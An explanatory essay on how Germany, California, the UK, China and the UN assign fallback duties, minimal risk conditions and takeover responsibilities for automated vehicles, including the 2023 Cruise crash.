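# Fallback duties and remote operators in automated vehicle regulation, and what they offer rules for AI agents

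## How driving automation is divided and who regulates it

Driverless taxis carry passengers in a growing number of cities in the United States and China. The International Energy Agency put the two countries' combined fleet at 8,000 vehicles in 2025, more than double the year before, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Suppose one of these taxis, with a passenger in the back and nobody in front, turns into a one-way street and is blocked by a fallen tree. It could mount the pavement or reverse out against the traffic, but its software follows traffic law, which forbids both, so the car stops and waits.

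When an ordinary car cannot go on, the driver has to notice the problem, act on it, and answer for the consequences if the car delays an ambulance or hits a cyclist as it pulls over. When a car has no driver, legislators have to assign each of these duties to somebody or something else, and they have made different choices.

Germany's Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires the car itself to detect when it cannot lawfully continue, stop safely and propose a manoeuvre to a technical supervisor, who decides remotely whether to allow it. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, provide for remote assistants, who may advise a stuck car but do not drive it. If the car breaks a traffic rule, a police officer can serve a notice on the manufacturer. So far, London's first robotaxi service still has a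 licensed driver in every car, who is legally responsible for the whole journey (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks through software tools with little human direction. They raise the same questions whenever the person meant to supervise them is away or too slow. Legislators have worked on these questions longer for vehicles than for AI agents. California's autonomous vehicle statute dates from 2012.

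### Terms and levels

Much of the legal vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a document engineers call J3016. SAE International is an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. It first issued J3016 in January 2014, and the April 2021 edition is still current. A successor is in preparation. Work on it began in August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, which still lists the new text as planned.

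The central term is the dynamic driving task, which covers the real-time work of driving: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip, so a dispatcher who sends a taxi to another address is not driving it.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. The word "sustained" excludes emergency braking and stability control, which intervene only momentarily. Every such system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it was built for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather or hours of the day. A system built for dry motorways is outside its domain on a wet one, even if it drives well there.

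Fallback is the response when something breaks or when the vehicle leaves its domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a person or the automated system brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which is roughly a safe stop.

J3016 has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. The top four matter here.

| Level | Who drives | Who watches the road | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
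| 2, partial | The person, while the system steers and controls speed | The person, all the time | The person |
| 3, conditional | The system, inside its domain | The system | A person, when the system asks |
| 4, high | The system, inside its domain | The system | The system |
| 5, full | The system, wherever a capable human could drive | The system | The system |

SAE International assigns these roles according to how the feature is designed, not how the person behaves. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control keeps the distance to the car ahead still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. The level also applies to the feature in use rather than the whole car, so one car can offer Level 2 in town and Level 3 on the motorway. A person's duties may therefore change several times in an hour as they press a button to switch features.

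Levels 3 and 4 differ in who must respond when the system can't continue, not in how well it drives. If two cars with the same sensors and equally good software meet heavy rain that neither system can handle on a motorway, the Level 3 car alerts the person in the seat, who must take over after some warning, typically a few seconds. The Level 4 car pulls over by itself if nobody takes the wheel. A Level 4 shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace may well drive much worse than a Level 3 saloon at motorway speed, and it ranks higher only because nobody has to take over. Users evidently found the two levels hard to tell apart, since SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving ‘Constitution’* lists a clearer distinction between them among the main changes of 2021, along with new terms for remote support.

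Even careful summaries can confuse Levels 4 and 5. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), gives the robotaxi as its example of Level 5, but a page later it counts the robotaxis that German makers plan to launch in 2026 as Level 4. Level 4 is correct, because robotaxis work only in areas that their operators have chosen and prepared.

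J3016 is a recommended practice, so it is legally binding only where a legislature or regulator has written it into the law, as California's has. California's definition of an automated driving system covers only systems that meet the April 2021 edition's description of Levels 3, 4 or 5, so a new edition would presumably change nothing there until the department amended its rules. The department does not have to accept a manufacturer's own label. It may use demonstrations, reports from other agencies and media coverage to decide whether a car reaches Level 3.

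Germany uses its own categories, which match the SAE levels in substance but not in name. Until 2026, its Act used "highly or fully automated" for SAE Level 3, while European Union law uses "fully automated" for Level 4. The German Act as amended in May 2026 calls Level 3 functions "automated" and Level 4 functions "autonomous".

### Three kinds of rule

A legislator who wants somebody to deal with the fallen tree can put the duty in three different places.

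Technical approval treats the vehicle as a product. An authority, or in some countries the manufacturer, confirms that the design meets set requirements before anyone may sell or register the vehicle. These requirements apply to the manufacturer and can require it to build a car that recognises when it is stuck and is able to stop safely.

A permit to operate is granted to a company, usually for a particular place. A company whose car is already approved may still need a permit to carry the public in a given city, and the authority can attach conditions about staffing, response times or reporting. If the company breaks them, the authority can restrict or withdraw the permit.

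Rules on conduct and liability determine what people must do on the road and who pays or faces punishment when something goes wrong. Most were written for human drivers before automation existed, so legislators have had to add to them or make exceptions.

A country can be far ahead in one of the three kinds of rule and have none of another. News reports that a country has "legalised driverless cars" rarely make clear which kind has changed.

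### The United Nations instruments

Vehicle approval is the most international of the three. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva, writes technical rules under two treaties, of 1958 and 1998. Countries that apply a regulation under the 1958 Agreement recognise each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one can sell in the others without further checks. The 1998 Agreement produces common rules but doesn't require countries to recognise each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement.

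UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), which falls under the 1958 Agreement, has been in force since 22 January 2021. It governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without further commands from the driver and are Level 3 in SAE's terms. UNECE described the Regulation as a first regulatory step, and its effect on the market has remained small. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both obtained German approval for Level 3 systems in production cars, but the parliamentary research service reports that early in 2026 both announced they would drop them, citing high costs and weak demand. In the studies and industry statements that the service reviewed, the largest obstacle to both Level 3 and Level 4 was the lack of common international rules, because without them manufacturers cannot sell enough cars outside Germany to make the systems profitable.

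On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted two instruments meant to fill that gap, a UN Regulation under the 1958 Agreement and a Global Technical Regulation under the 1998 Agreement. Their content is essentially the same, and they cover automated driving systems in general but exclude driver assistance. A manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It must also keep monitoring and reporting after launch. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the system has to drive at least as well as a competent human.

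The method is unusual for vehicle law. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a page in GlobalAutoRegs' online archive of UN vehicle documents. The manufacturer's own safety case will therefore probably set out much of what a particular car must do in a fallback, and the authority will have to judge that case.

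It is now fairly certain that the new UN Regulation is No. 185 and the accompanying GTR is No. 26. The June amendments replaced a placeholder in the draft Regulation with 185, and an October workshop document on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) uses both numbers. As of early December 2026, No. 185 is not yet binding. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that the Secretary-General received the draft Regulation on 28 July 2026, and that it counts as adopted unless enough objections arrive within six months of the notice. That points to entry into force in late January 2027 at the earliest, and the secretary of the responsible working party also told AFP that he expected January. UN News expected entry into force about a month after the vote, which cannot be right.

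The Global Technical Regulation needed no such waiting period, but it has no effect in a country until that country turns it into national law. Canada voted for it but still has to write domestic rules, according to Electric Autonomy's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In January, in statements reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions, and the American delegate said the United States intended to put the draft out for public comment. Safety requirements in the large markets may therefore diverge again, though they would start from a common text.

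Neither instrument covers who may run a driverless taxi in a given city or who pays when it hits someone. The car industry's representative welcomed the drafts in March but asked for more harmonisation of national rules on allowing the systems to be used.

### Germany, California and the United Kingdom

Germany has all three kinds of rule in one statute. The 2017 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allowed Level 3 automation. The person who switches the system on remains the legal driver even while not steering. They may turn their attention away from traffic but must take over when the system signals them to. The Act relies largely on international rules, such as UN Regulation 157, for technical requirements.

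The 2021 amendment also allowed Level 4 vehicles with no driver, within approved operating areas. Either the Federal Motor Transport Authority must approve the vehicle's design or the manufacturer must obtain an EU approval, which so far covers only small series of up to 1,500 vehicles a year. Another authority, usually a state one, must approve the operating area. The Act then divides the continuing duties among the manufacturer, the technical supervisor and the keeper, who is the person or company that runs the vehicle at its own expense. Ordinances followed on the details of Level 4 approval in 2022 and on remote driving in 2025. These rules are all in force, but the research service found neither Level 3 nor Level 4 in significant use.

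California regulates automated vehicles mainly through permits to test and deploy them, because the federal government sets vehicle design standards. The California DMV announced the adoption of its present rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A manufacturer must test first with a safety driver in the seat and then without a driver before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, which the old rules kept off the roads altogether. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case. The police notice to the manufacturer is a conduct rule within this permit system, and it is unusual because it addresses a company for something that traffic law normally holds against a driver. Some provisions took effect at once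 and others follow in stages, so a particular duty may not apply yet.

The United Kingdom's statute is the most ambitious of the three, but the smallest share of it is in force. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers the authorisation of vehicles, permits for passenger services, and the legal position of companies and of people in the driver's seat. The government brought Part 5, which covers passenger permits, into force on 15 May 2026, three weeks after Lightwood (2026) presented the detailed regulations to Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. The government issues the permits, but the local licensing authority must consent if a service resembles a taxi or private hire service. In London that authority is Transport for London. It has promised guidance on how it will decide but has not given a date, according to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's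 driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026).

By early September no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London. Uber and the British company Wayve started their paid service there on 3 September under the older private hire rules, which is why there is a driver in the seat. The rest of the Act can't take effect until further regulations are made. The UK government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* is working towards 2027, and TaxiPoint, a trade news site, puts full implementation in the second half of that year.

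## Fallback and the minimal risk condition

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the text of the state's 2026 rules, lets a human user perform fallback after a failure or a departure from the operational design domain either by driving or by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. The automated system can only do the second.

The failure can be anywhere in the vehicle. A burst tyre counts if the system can no longer drive reliably with it, and so does a fault that only makes the system drive worse.

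A takeover request is the signal that comes before fallback in a Level 3 car. If the person takes the wheel in the time allowed and drives home, the fallback is complete without the car stopping. If nobody responds, the car may have to stop by itself, and the term for this varies between vocabularies. J3016 calls it a "failure mitigation strategy" and treats it as a function of the vehicle, not of the driving system. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020), a glossary entry from the British standards body, lists an unanswered request among the ordinary reasons for reaching a minimal risk condition.

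An emergency manoeuvre is part of driving. A car that brakes hard for a child and then carries on has not failed or left its domain. UN Regulation 157 distinguishes emergency braking from the stop after an unanswered request partly by deceleration, which is more than 5 metres per second squared in emergency braking and should normally be no more than 4 in the stop.

A person initiates an override, and may do so even when the system is working properly. For example, a Level 3 driver might take the wheel to leave the motorway early, and German law requires the car to allow this at any time. The occupants of a German Level 4 car can also switch off the driving function, but they may not include anyone who can drive, so the car must then bring itself to a minimal risk condition.

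A vehicle that has stopped at the end of a fallback can look exactly like one that has stopped at a red light or a passenger's destination. Other drivers cannot see why it stopped, which is a good argument for the hazard lights that German law requires.

### Competing definitions

Regulators roughly agree on the purpose of a minimal risk condition, but they differ on whether the vehicle must stop, where it should stop and whose safety counts.

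| Definition | What the vehicle must reach | What the definition omits |
|---|---|---|
| J3016, 2021 | A stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash | Where to stop; harm other than crashes |
| California, 2018 | A "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle adopts automatically | Any need to stop; departure from the operational design domain; a stop made by a person |
| California, 2026 | A "stable, stopped condition", in nearly the same words as J3016 | Where to stop; harm other than crashes |
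| Germany, § 1d(4) | A standstill at the safest possible place, with hazard lights on | Who judges the place; how long the vehicle may stay there |
| UN instruments, 2026 | A "mitigated risk condition", normally a full stop | How to get there; where the vehicle should end up |

The 2018 definition, preserved in *Section 227.02* of the California Code of Regulations, was still in force in March 2024. It applied when either the driving system failed or a human driver failed to respond properly to a takeover request. Since it didn't require a stop, a car moving along the hard shoulder at walking pace could have met it. The 2026 definition requires a stop and also covers one made by a human user.

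BSI changed its definition in the same direction in 2020. In January it described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it required a stable, stopped condition reached in order to "reduce" the risk of a crash. The weaker verb is more realistic, because nobody at the roadside can show that a particular stop was the least dangerous one possible. The UN's word "mitigated" has the same advantage.

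It is harder to decide how much to expect of a system once something has gone wrong. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an attainable minimal risk condition from an expected one. The attainable condition is the best that the vehicle can reach given the limits of its driving system, its other equipment and its surroundings. The expected condition allows for limits in the other equipment and the surroundings, but not in the driving system.

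Suppose a car on a motorway loses the sensor covering its right side, where the hard shoulder is. Its steering and brakes still work, and the shoulder is empty. If the system cannot change lanes without that sensor, the attainable condition is a stop in the lane. The expected condition is a stop on the shoulder, because a better designed system would have had a second sensor. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society argues that J3016 defines "minimal risk condition" as the attainable condition, although people often use the term for the expected one, even in J3016 itself.

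If a regulator requires only the attainable condition, a manufacturer whose system can do less has to meet a lower standard. The expected condition is a better test of the design, but someone then has to decide what a reasonable design would have achieved, and J3016 gives no measure for that.

Germany's definition seems closer to the expected condition. Its purpose is the greatest possible safety for the people in the vehicle, other road users and third parties, with due regard to traffic. But the Act does not settle whether "possible" means possible for that particular car on that day.

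### When a German vehicle must stop itself

Section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz text as amended in May 2026, requires a Level 4 vehicle to be able to bring itself to a minimal risk condition when:

- it could continue only by breaking traffic law;
- the technical supervisor has specified a manoeuvre that would endanger people;
- it reaches a limit of its driving system;
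- a technical fault impairs the autonomous driving function;
- it reaches the edge of its approved operating area;
- the supervisor or an occupant deactivates the function;
- the radio link breaks;
- someone gains unauthorised access to that link.

The vehicle must detect each of these conditions and respond to it, and the manufacturer must make a binding declaration to the Federal Motor Transport Authority that the vehicle can do so. The supervisor's work mostly begins after the stop, when they must immediately contact the occupants and start the measures needed to keep traffic safe.

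The most unusual trigger is a dangerous instruction. German law lets the supervisor release a stuck vehicle, but the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse one that would endanger people. A tired or mistaken supervisor therefore cannot order the vehicle into oncoming traffic, at least if its sensors can detect the traffic.

The vehicle does not always have to stop when some other impairment prevents it from handling the driving task alone. The Act also accepts a design in which the vehicle prompts the supervisor, in good time, to specify a manoeuvre and then carries it out by itself. The vehicle must report any loss of function to the supervisor immediately, even if it can still drive.

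The list of design requirements in § 1e(2) does not mention collisions. A collision that damages the car will usually count as a fault, but a light impact with a pedestrian may leave every sensor and motor working. Other provisions of German law cover drivers' duties after an accident, but the gap in the design requirements remains. The UN drafters have tried to fill the same gap in their own texts.

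### The 2026 UN instruments

UN Regulation 185 and its companion Global Technical Regulation distinguish features designed with a fallback user from those designed without one. The working papers call them ADSF-1 and ADSF-2. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary that compares terms across national and international rules, a fallback user must be inside the vehicle under the UN rules but can also be remote under J3016.

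If a feature has a fallback user, the system must continuously assess whether that person is awake and correctly seated. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the American car industry's trade body, supported the principle in its comments on the draft but complained that neither term was defined well enough. The Alliance takes "awake" to mean not sleeping, and "correctly seated" to mean not reclined or too far from the controls. The person must also have contact with the steering control before the system completes the handover.

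If the handover fails, the system must fall back to a mitigated risk condition. The drafters are still debating exactly when the fallback should start. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed new wording, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs. The system would end the handover and start the fallback if the available time ran out and the person was still not suitably engaged. If there was too little time for a handover, the system would go straight to the fallback. These proposals are for the next version, so the adopted text is presumably less clear on both points than their sponsors would like.

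A feature without a fallback user has to reach the minimal risk condition on its own. In April, SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to a draft explanation implying that such features could meet a lower standard. Under its interpretation, features with and without a fallback user must aim to stop in a safe location and comply with traffic rules after leaving the operational design domain.

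The situations that call for a mitigated risk condition overlap with the German list. A British working paper on GlobalAutoRegs lists collisions, faults, departures from the domain, failed handovers and remote termination, in which somebody elsewhere disables the feature. Under a proposed explanation on GlobalAutoRegs, faults include warning signals from other vehicle systems, defects that a human driver would have felt or heard without any warning light, and failures inside the driving system.

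The instruments are much less specific about what should happen next. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which the performance requirements determine when a mitigated risk condition is necessary, but not how to reach it or what the final state should be. Under the proposed guidance, the vehicle would be expected to come to a full stop with the parking brake on, and perhaps the hazard lights. The examples given are stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, and driving to the nearest parking space. These carry very different risks, and the manufacturer will have to justify the choice in its safety case.

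The reporting rules also have a weakness. Manufacturers must report a failure to achieve the minimal risk condition when it was necessary. But SAE pointed out in an April paper on GlobalAutoRegs that, under that heading at least, they need not report a vehicle that achieves it in an unsafe place, and that the Regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. The same applies to conflicts with other road users on the way to the stop. A regulator who relied only on the number of reported failures could see none from a fleet that regularly stopped on blind bends.

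China has been more prescriptive. Its mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, appeared on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, if the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and must aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This requirement is easier to test than the UN approach, though it suits motorways better than narrow city streets, where there may be no free roadside.

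### Where a stop is dangerous

A car that halts in a live lane satisfies the definitions in J3016 and California's 2026 rules, provided the stop reduces the risk of a crash compared with driving on. It probably does for a car that has lost its forward sensors, but not for one with a minor fault 200 metres before a lay-by. The German definition handles the second case better because it requires the car to stop in the safest possible place, which will rarely be the lane if the car can still reach the lay-by.

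Standing still on a railway crossing may be the most dangerous thing a car can do. A manufacturer could still argue that a car stopped there met the wording of J3016, because it was stable and stopped, and the system had stopped it to reduce risk. The argument is weak but not absurd, since the definition refers to the purpose of the stop and contains no test of the place. German law is again better, because reaching a minimal risk condition includes driving to the place where the vehicle will stand. A car that loses its radio link on the tracks should therefore clear them before stopping. If the motor has failed, no definition helps, so the system has to avoid stopping on the crossing in the first place, for example by waiting to enter until there is room on the far side.

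The German Act requires the vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the radio link breaks, and links often break in tunnels. A vehicle that stopped in the tunnel would leave its passengers where smoke collects, rescuers have trouble getting in and the supervisor cannot reach them. The sensible reading is that the vehicle should drive out before stopping if it can do so safely. The authority can also consider reception when it decides whether to approve an operating area that includes a tunnel.

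A driverless car in front of a fire engine may pose almost no risk of a crash, but it does harm by delaying help for somebody else. Definitions that mention only crashes ignore this harm. Germany's reference to third parties could cover the people in a burning house, but it doesn't give a clear rule about fire engines.

Regulators have mostly dealt with this outside the definition. The UN Regulation limits unreasonable disruption of traffic, and British guidance proposals on GlobalAutoRegs cover instructions from police officers and other "road safety agents", including orders to move out of the way. The driving system must have some strategy to detect and respond to such orders, but the manufacturer can supplement it with remote intervention or let the officer drive the car. Under California DMV rules, emergency officials can send a message that identifies an area, and the manufacturer must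 then direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Such instructions work well for cars that can still move, but a car that has already stopped because of a fault may be unable to obey them.

California also has manufacturers report "vehicle immobilizations" separately, and the definitions suggest why. A count of minimal risk conditions would not distinguish a car that waits at the kerb for twenty seconds while a remote assistant looks at the scene from one that blocks a junction for an hour, because both have reached that condition. A count of system failures would miss many of the stuck cars, such as one that is working properly but is stuck behind a fallen tree.

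If the state counted every fallback against the company, the company would also have a reason to make its cars drive on in doubtful cases. Counting immobilisations instead gives it a reason to reduce how long cars stay stuck and how often they need rescuing, without discouraging it from having them stop when they should.

### The Cruise crash

The best-known harm from a badly chosen stop occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and came to a halt. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, moving about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 mph, according to the state's order suspending Cruise's driverless permits, issued later that month. She survived with serious injuries.

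An engineering analysis that Cruise commissioned, published in January 2024, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The car therefore tried to leave the traffic lane, which is a reasonable response to a side impact if the car can still drive. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stopped after a collision of this kind.

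California's old definition, which applied at the time, required only a low-risk operating condition. The newer definitions might not have prevented the manoeuvre either. A system required to find the safest possible place will normally choose the kerb over the middle of the road, and the German wording strongly supports that choice. The kerb was the wrong choice here because the woman was under the car, and the software had not recognised that she was there.

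Pulling over is therefore more driving, and the system must understand its surroundings just after a collision or fault. Even braking in the lane can cause a rear-end crash. Manufacturers have to test the manoeuvre as carefully as the rest of the driving, and a regulator who checks only whether the car stopped will overlook how it did so.

The draft Global Technical Regulation dealt with the Cruise situation by requiring a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it otherwise. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that this seems to assume help will be nearby, but emergency response times vary greatly across the United States. A car that waits half an hour for a police officer in the lane of a dark rural highway puts its passengers and the next driver at risk.

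Whether the car should stay put or pull over depends on what it can tell about the collision. If it cannot rule out a person underneath, it should not move. If it has hit a deer on a motorway and its sensors have a clear view all round, the shoulder is probably better. For vehicles without a fallback user, the proposed guidance on GlobalAutoRegs describes an exception for when someone needs to move the vehicle before anyone can verify the state of its driving system. An appropriate user may take control, or the road safety agent may drive it manually. This lets a human judge whether moving is safe, but only after one has arrived.

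### Why a stop remains the default

None of this is a good argument against stopping as the default. A stationary car adds no speed to a collision, and other drivers can usually see it and go round it. Driving on requires correct perception, prediction and control, which a serious fault calls into question. A simple backup computer with working brakes can stop the car in its lane after the main system has failed, and engineers can test that function thoroughly because it has so few parts.

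Stopping also allows more time for a decision. A German car stopped behind the fallen tree can wait while the supervisor looks at the scene before releasing a manoeuvre, so it doesn't have to determine within seconds whether mounting the pavement is justified. If the car had to choose between breaking the law and endangering someone while still moving, a mistake would be far harder to correct.

The default of stopping is weakest on fast roads and in places where the car blocks other people. The risk grows the longer the car stays there, and much of the benefit of stopping depends on how soon somebody clears it away. That can take a long time if many cars stop at once and the operators cannot keep up. These problems are a reason to require a better stopping place where the car can reach one, and to give a person a duty to deal with the car afterwards, but they don't justify letting a system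 that may no longer detect its surroundings properly keep driving.

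## The person in the seat who must take over

The fallback user of a Level 3 car may look away from the road while the system drives but must stay able to take over. SAE International's J3016 calls this being receptive and compares it to hearing a fire alarm, which people notice without watching for it. A fallback user can read or watch a film, but cannot sleep or move to the back seat. A Level 2 driver must stay engaged in driving, because under the UN rules on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage.

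Under SAE's 2021 definition of Level 3, which Hogan Lovells' *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021) reproduces, a fallback user must respond to requests to take over and also be receptive to failures in other vehicle systems that affect the driving. A broken suspension part, for example, may shake the whole car before any sensor registers it. The person therefore still has to notice a few problems without being alerted, and countries disagree about how much they should have to notice.

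### The timed sequence in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets out a takeover second by second and calls the takeover request a "transition demand". The United Nations lists 57 parties that apply the regulation. The figures below come from the UNECE text in force since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs lists four later supplements, which deal with other matters, such as data records, electromagnetic interference and lane changes. In June 2026, the World Forum adopted 92 amendments to fit older regulations to automated vehicles. Regulation 157 was among those proposed for amendment, but any change to it would probably not apply before 2027.

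Drivers can use these systems only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The top speed is 130 km/h, or 60 km/h if the car can't change lanes while bringing itself to a stop.

| Point in the sequence | What the Regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Before the system switches on | The driver is in the seat, belted and available |
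| While it drives | At least two separate signs of availability in the last 30 seconds |
| Too few signs | An immediate warning, then a takeover request after 15 seconds at the latest |
| Driver out of the seat for more than a second, or unbelted | A takeover request |
| Start of the request | A visual signal plus sound or vibration; the car's own screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving |
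| 4 seconds later at the latest | A stronger warning that includes vibration, unless the car is standing still |
| 10 seconds after the request at the earliest | The car starts its own stopping manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| During that manoeuvre | Hazard lights, and braking that should normally not exceed 4 metres per second squared |

At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds after the request. If it then brakes at the normal limit, it needs another nine seconds and roughly 160 metres to stop. The driver can still take the wheel while the car is braking. Ten seconds is a minimum, and the Regulation gives no general maximum. If the system knows in advance where it must hand over, such as at a motorway exit, it must ask early enough for the car to stop before that point.

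Drivers do not always get ten seconds to take over. If the brakes fail or a tyre suddenly loses pressure, the car may begin stopping at once. For events the system could not foresee, such as a load falling off a lorry, it must issue the request as soon as it detects them, however close they are.

The availability check is fairly easy to pass. The signs it accepts can include blinking, deliberate head or body movements, and use of the controls, so somebody absorbed in a film will pass. If a driver faints just after giving the last sign, 45 seconds could go by before the system issues a takeover request, and the car would then wait at least ten more seconds before starting to stop. At 130 km/h, it would travel almost two kilometres in that time. The system is still driving throughout, so the delay becomes dangerous mainly if something else goes wrong.

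The Regulation requires more for the handover. A driver who simply takes hold of the wheel in response to the request gets control only if the system confirms that they are attentive. One sign is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or turning their head towards the driving task. A driver can show one of these signs without having understood the traffic.

The new UN Regulation 185 also includes a check on where the user is looking. A proposal for its guidance, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, divides the relevant area into the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Depending on the system and the situation, a look at one of these could be enough to satisfy the check, though a driver who looked only at the instrument display would learn very little about a lorry in the next lane.

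### Germany's duty to notice the obvious

Regulation 157 leaves the driver's conduct to national law. In Germany, section 1b of the Road Traffic Act sets out the duties of the person who switched on the system and remains the legal driver. Under the Bundesministerium der Justiz text, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to resume driving at any time.

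The person in the seat must take over without delay either when the system asks them to or when they recognise, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system as intended no longer exist.

The Act does not set a time limit in seconds. It requires the driver to take over *unverzüglich* ("without delay"), which in German civil law means without culpable delay, so a court would presumably ask how fast this driver could reasonably have acted. A driver who needs eight seconds to put down a laptop and take the wheel may well have complied, but one who finishes an email first has not.

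The driver relies mainly on the car to detect when to take over. Section 1a requires the car to recognise this need and signal it perceptibly, leaving the driver enough time to respond. The car must also alert the driver to any use that contradicts the manufacturer's system description. The manufacturer must make a binding declaration that the car meets these requirements.

The hard case is when the car fails to detect a problem and the driver doesn't notice it either. Imagine a system not designed for rain. A storm begins, a faulty sensor misses it, and the car drives on without issuing a takeover request while the driver reads. If the car then slides into another vehicle, did obvious circumstances require the driver to take over?

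The better reading of the Act is that a circumstance is "obvious" if a driver who is lawfully doing something else would notice it. Rain hammering on the roof, repeated horns, violent shaking or a smell of burning would probably qualify, but faded lane markings would not. A strict court could hold that the rain was obvious because anybody looking through the windscreen would have seen it. But the Act allows the driver to look away, and that permission would be worthless if drivers had to keep watching the road to avoid blame.

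Some cases remain difficult even on that reading. If a system's lower limit is an outside temperature of 3°C and the dashboard shows 2°C, the driver can see the temperature but must remember the limit from the manual to recognise the problem. The car can compare the two far more reliably than a person can. A court should be slow to call the problem obvious, though it will be judging in hindsight, as the court was in the prosecution of the Uber test driver after the fatal Arizona crash of 2018.

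Section 1b also has the awkward side effect of making cautious drivers responsible for slightly more than absorbed ones, at least where the danger is visible but silent. A driver who glances up, sees the problem and hesitates has recognised it and so has a duty to act, while one who never looks up has that duty only if the problem was obvious.

### The British user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* draws a sharper boundary. It creates the "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. This person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven. In the rainstorm, a British user-in-charge would be immune even if the rain was deafening, because the car had issued no takeover request. Noticing the problem is entirely the system's job, and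 Addleshaw Goddard's *Why is the AV Act important?* explains that the company responsible for the system is liable instead of the user.

After a takeover request, the immunity lasts until the end of the transition period, which is the time the person has to take over. It then ends whether or not they have responded. After that, the law treats them as a driver who acted in the same way, so someone still watching a film would presumably be treated as a driver who had let go of the wheel. They can regain protection if the offence results from the car breaching particular requirements of its authorisation.

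A person who does take over may face a situation the car created. If the car drifts towards a cyclist and hands over two seconds before the collision, the immunity can still cover the driver for what the car did. They lose it if their own driving after the handover also contributed to the collision and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Those circumstances include how much notice they had, and a careful driver can't do much with two seconds' notice.

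There are several exceptions to the immunity:

- someone has deliberately interfered with the vehicle's equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised conditions, and the user-in-charge did this or knew of it;
- the offence concerns where the vehicle has stopped, and the user-in-charge has voluntarily left it there;
- the vehicle has entered or remained on a road without payment of the toll or charge.

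The user-in-charge is still legally the driver for other purposes. Addleshaw Goddard note that the user-in-charge must not use a mobile phone and must make sure passengers wear seat belts. A user-in-charge who climbs into the back keeps the driver's legal position until another person takes over or the feature is disengaged, and appears to lose the immunity because they are no longer in a position to control the vehicle.

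The car's records are important because, in a prosecution, the person has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended. Few people could show from memory whether a warning began nine or eleven seconds before a crash. Regulation 157 helps because the system can't be switched on unless its data storage, which records interactions between the system and the driver, is working. If their defence is instead that the car breached its requirements, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

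None of this protects anyone yet, because this part of the Act, like some others, needs further regulations before it takes effect. A car approved under Regulation 157 can qualify for the government's list of self-driving vehicles, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. Being on the list doesn't bring the new immunity.

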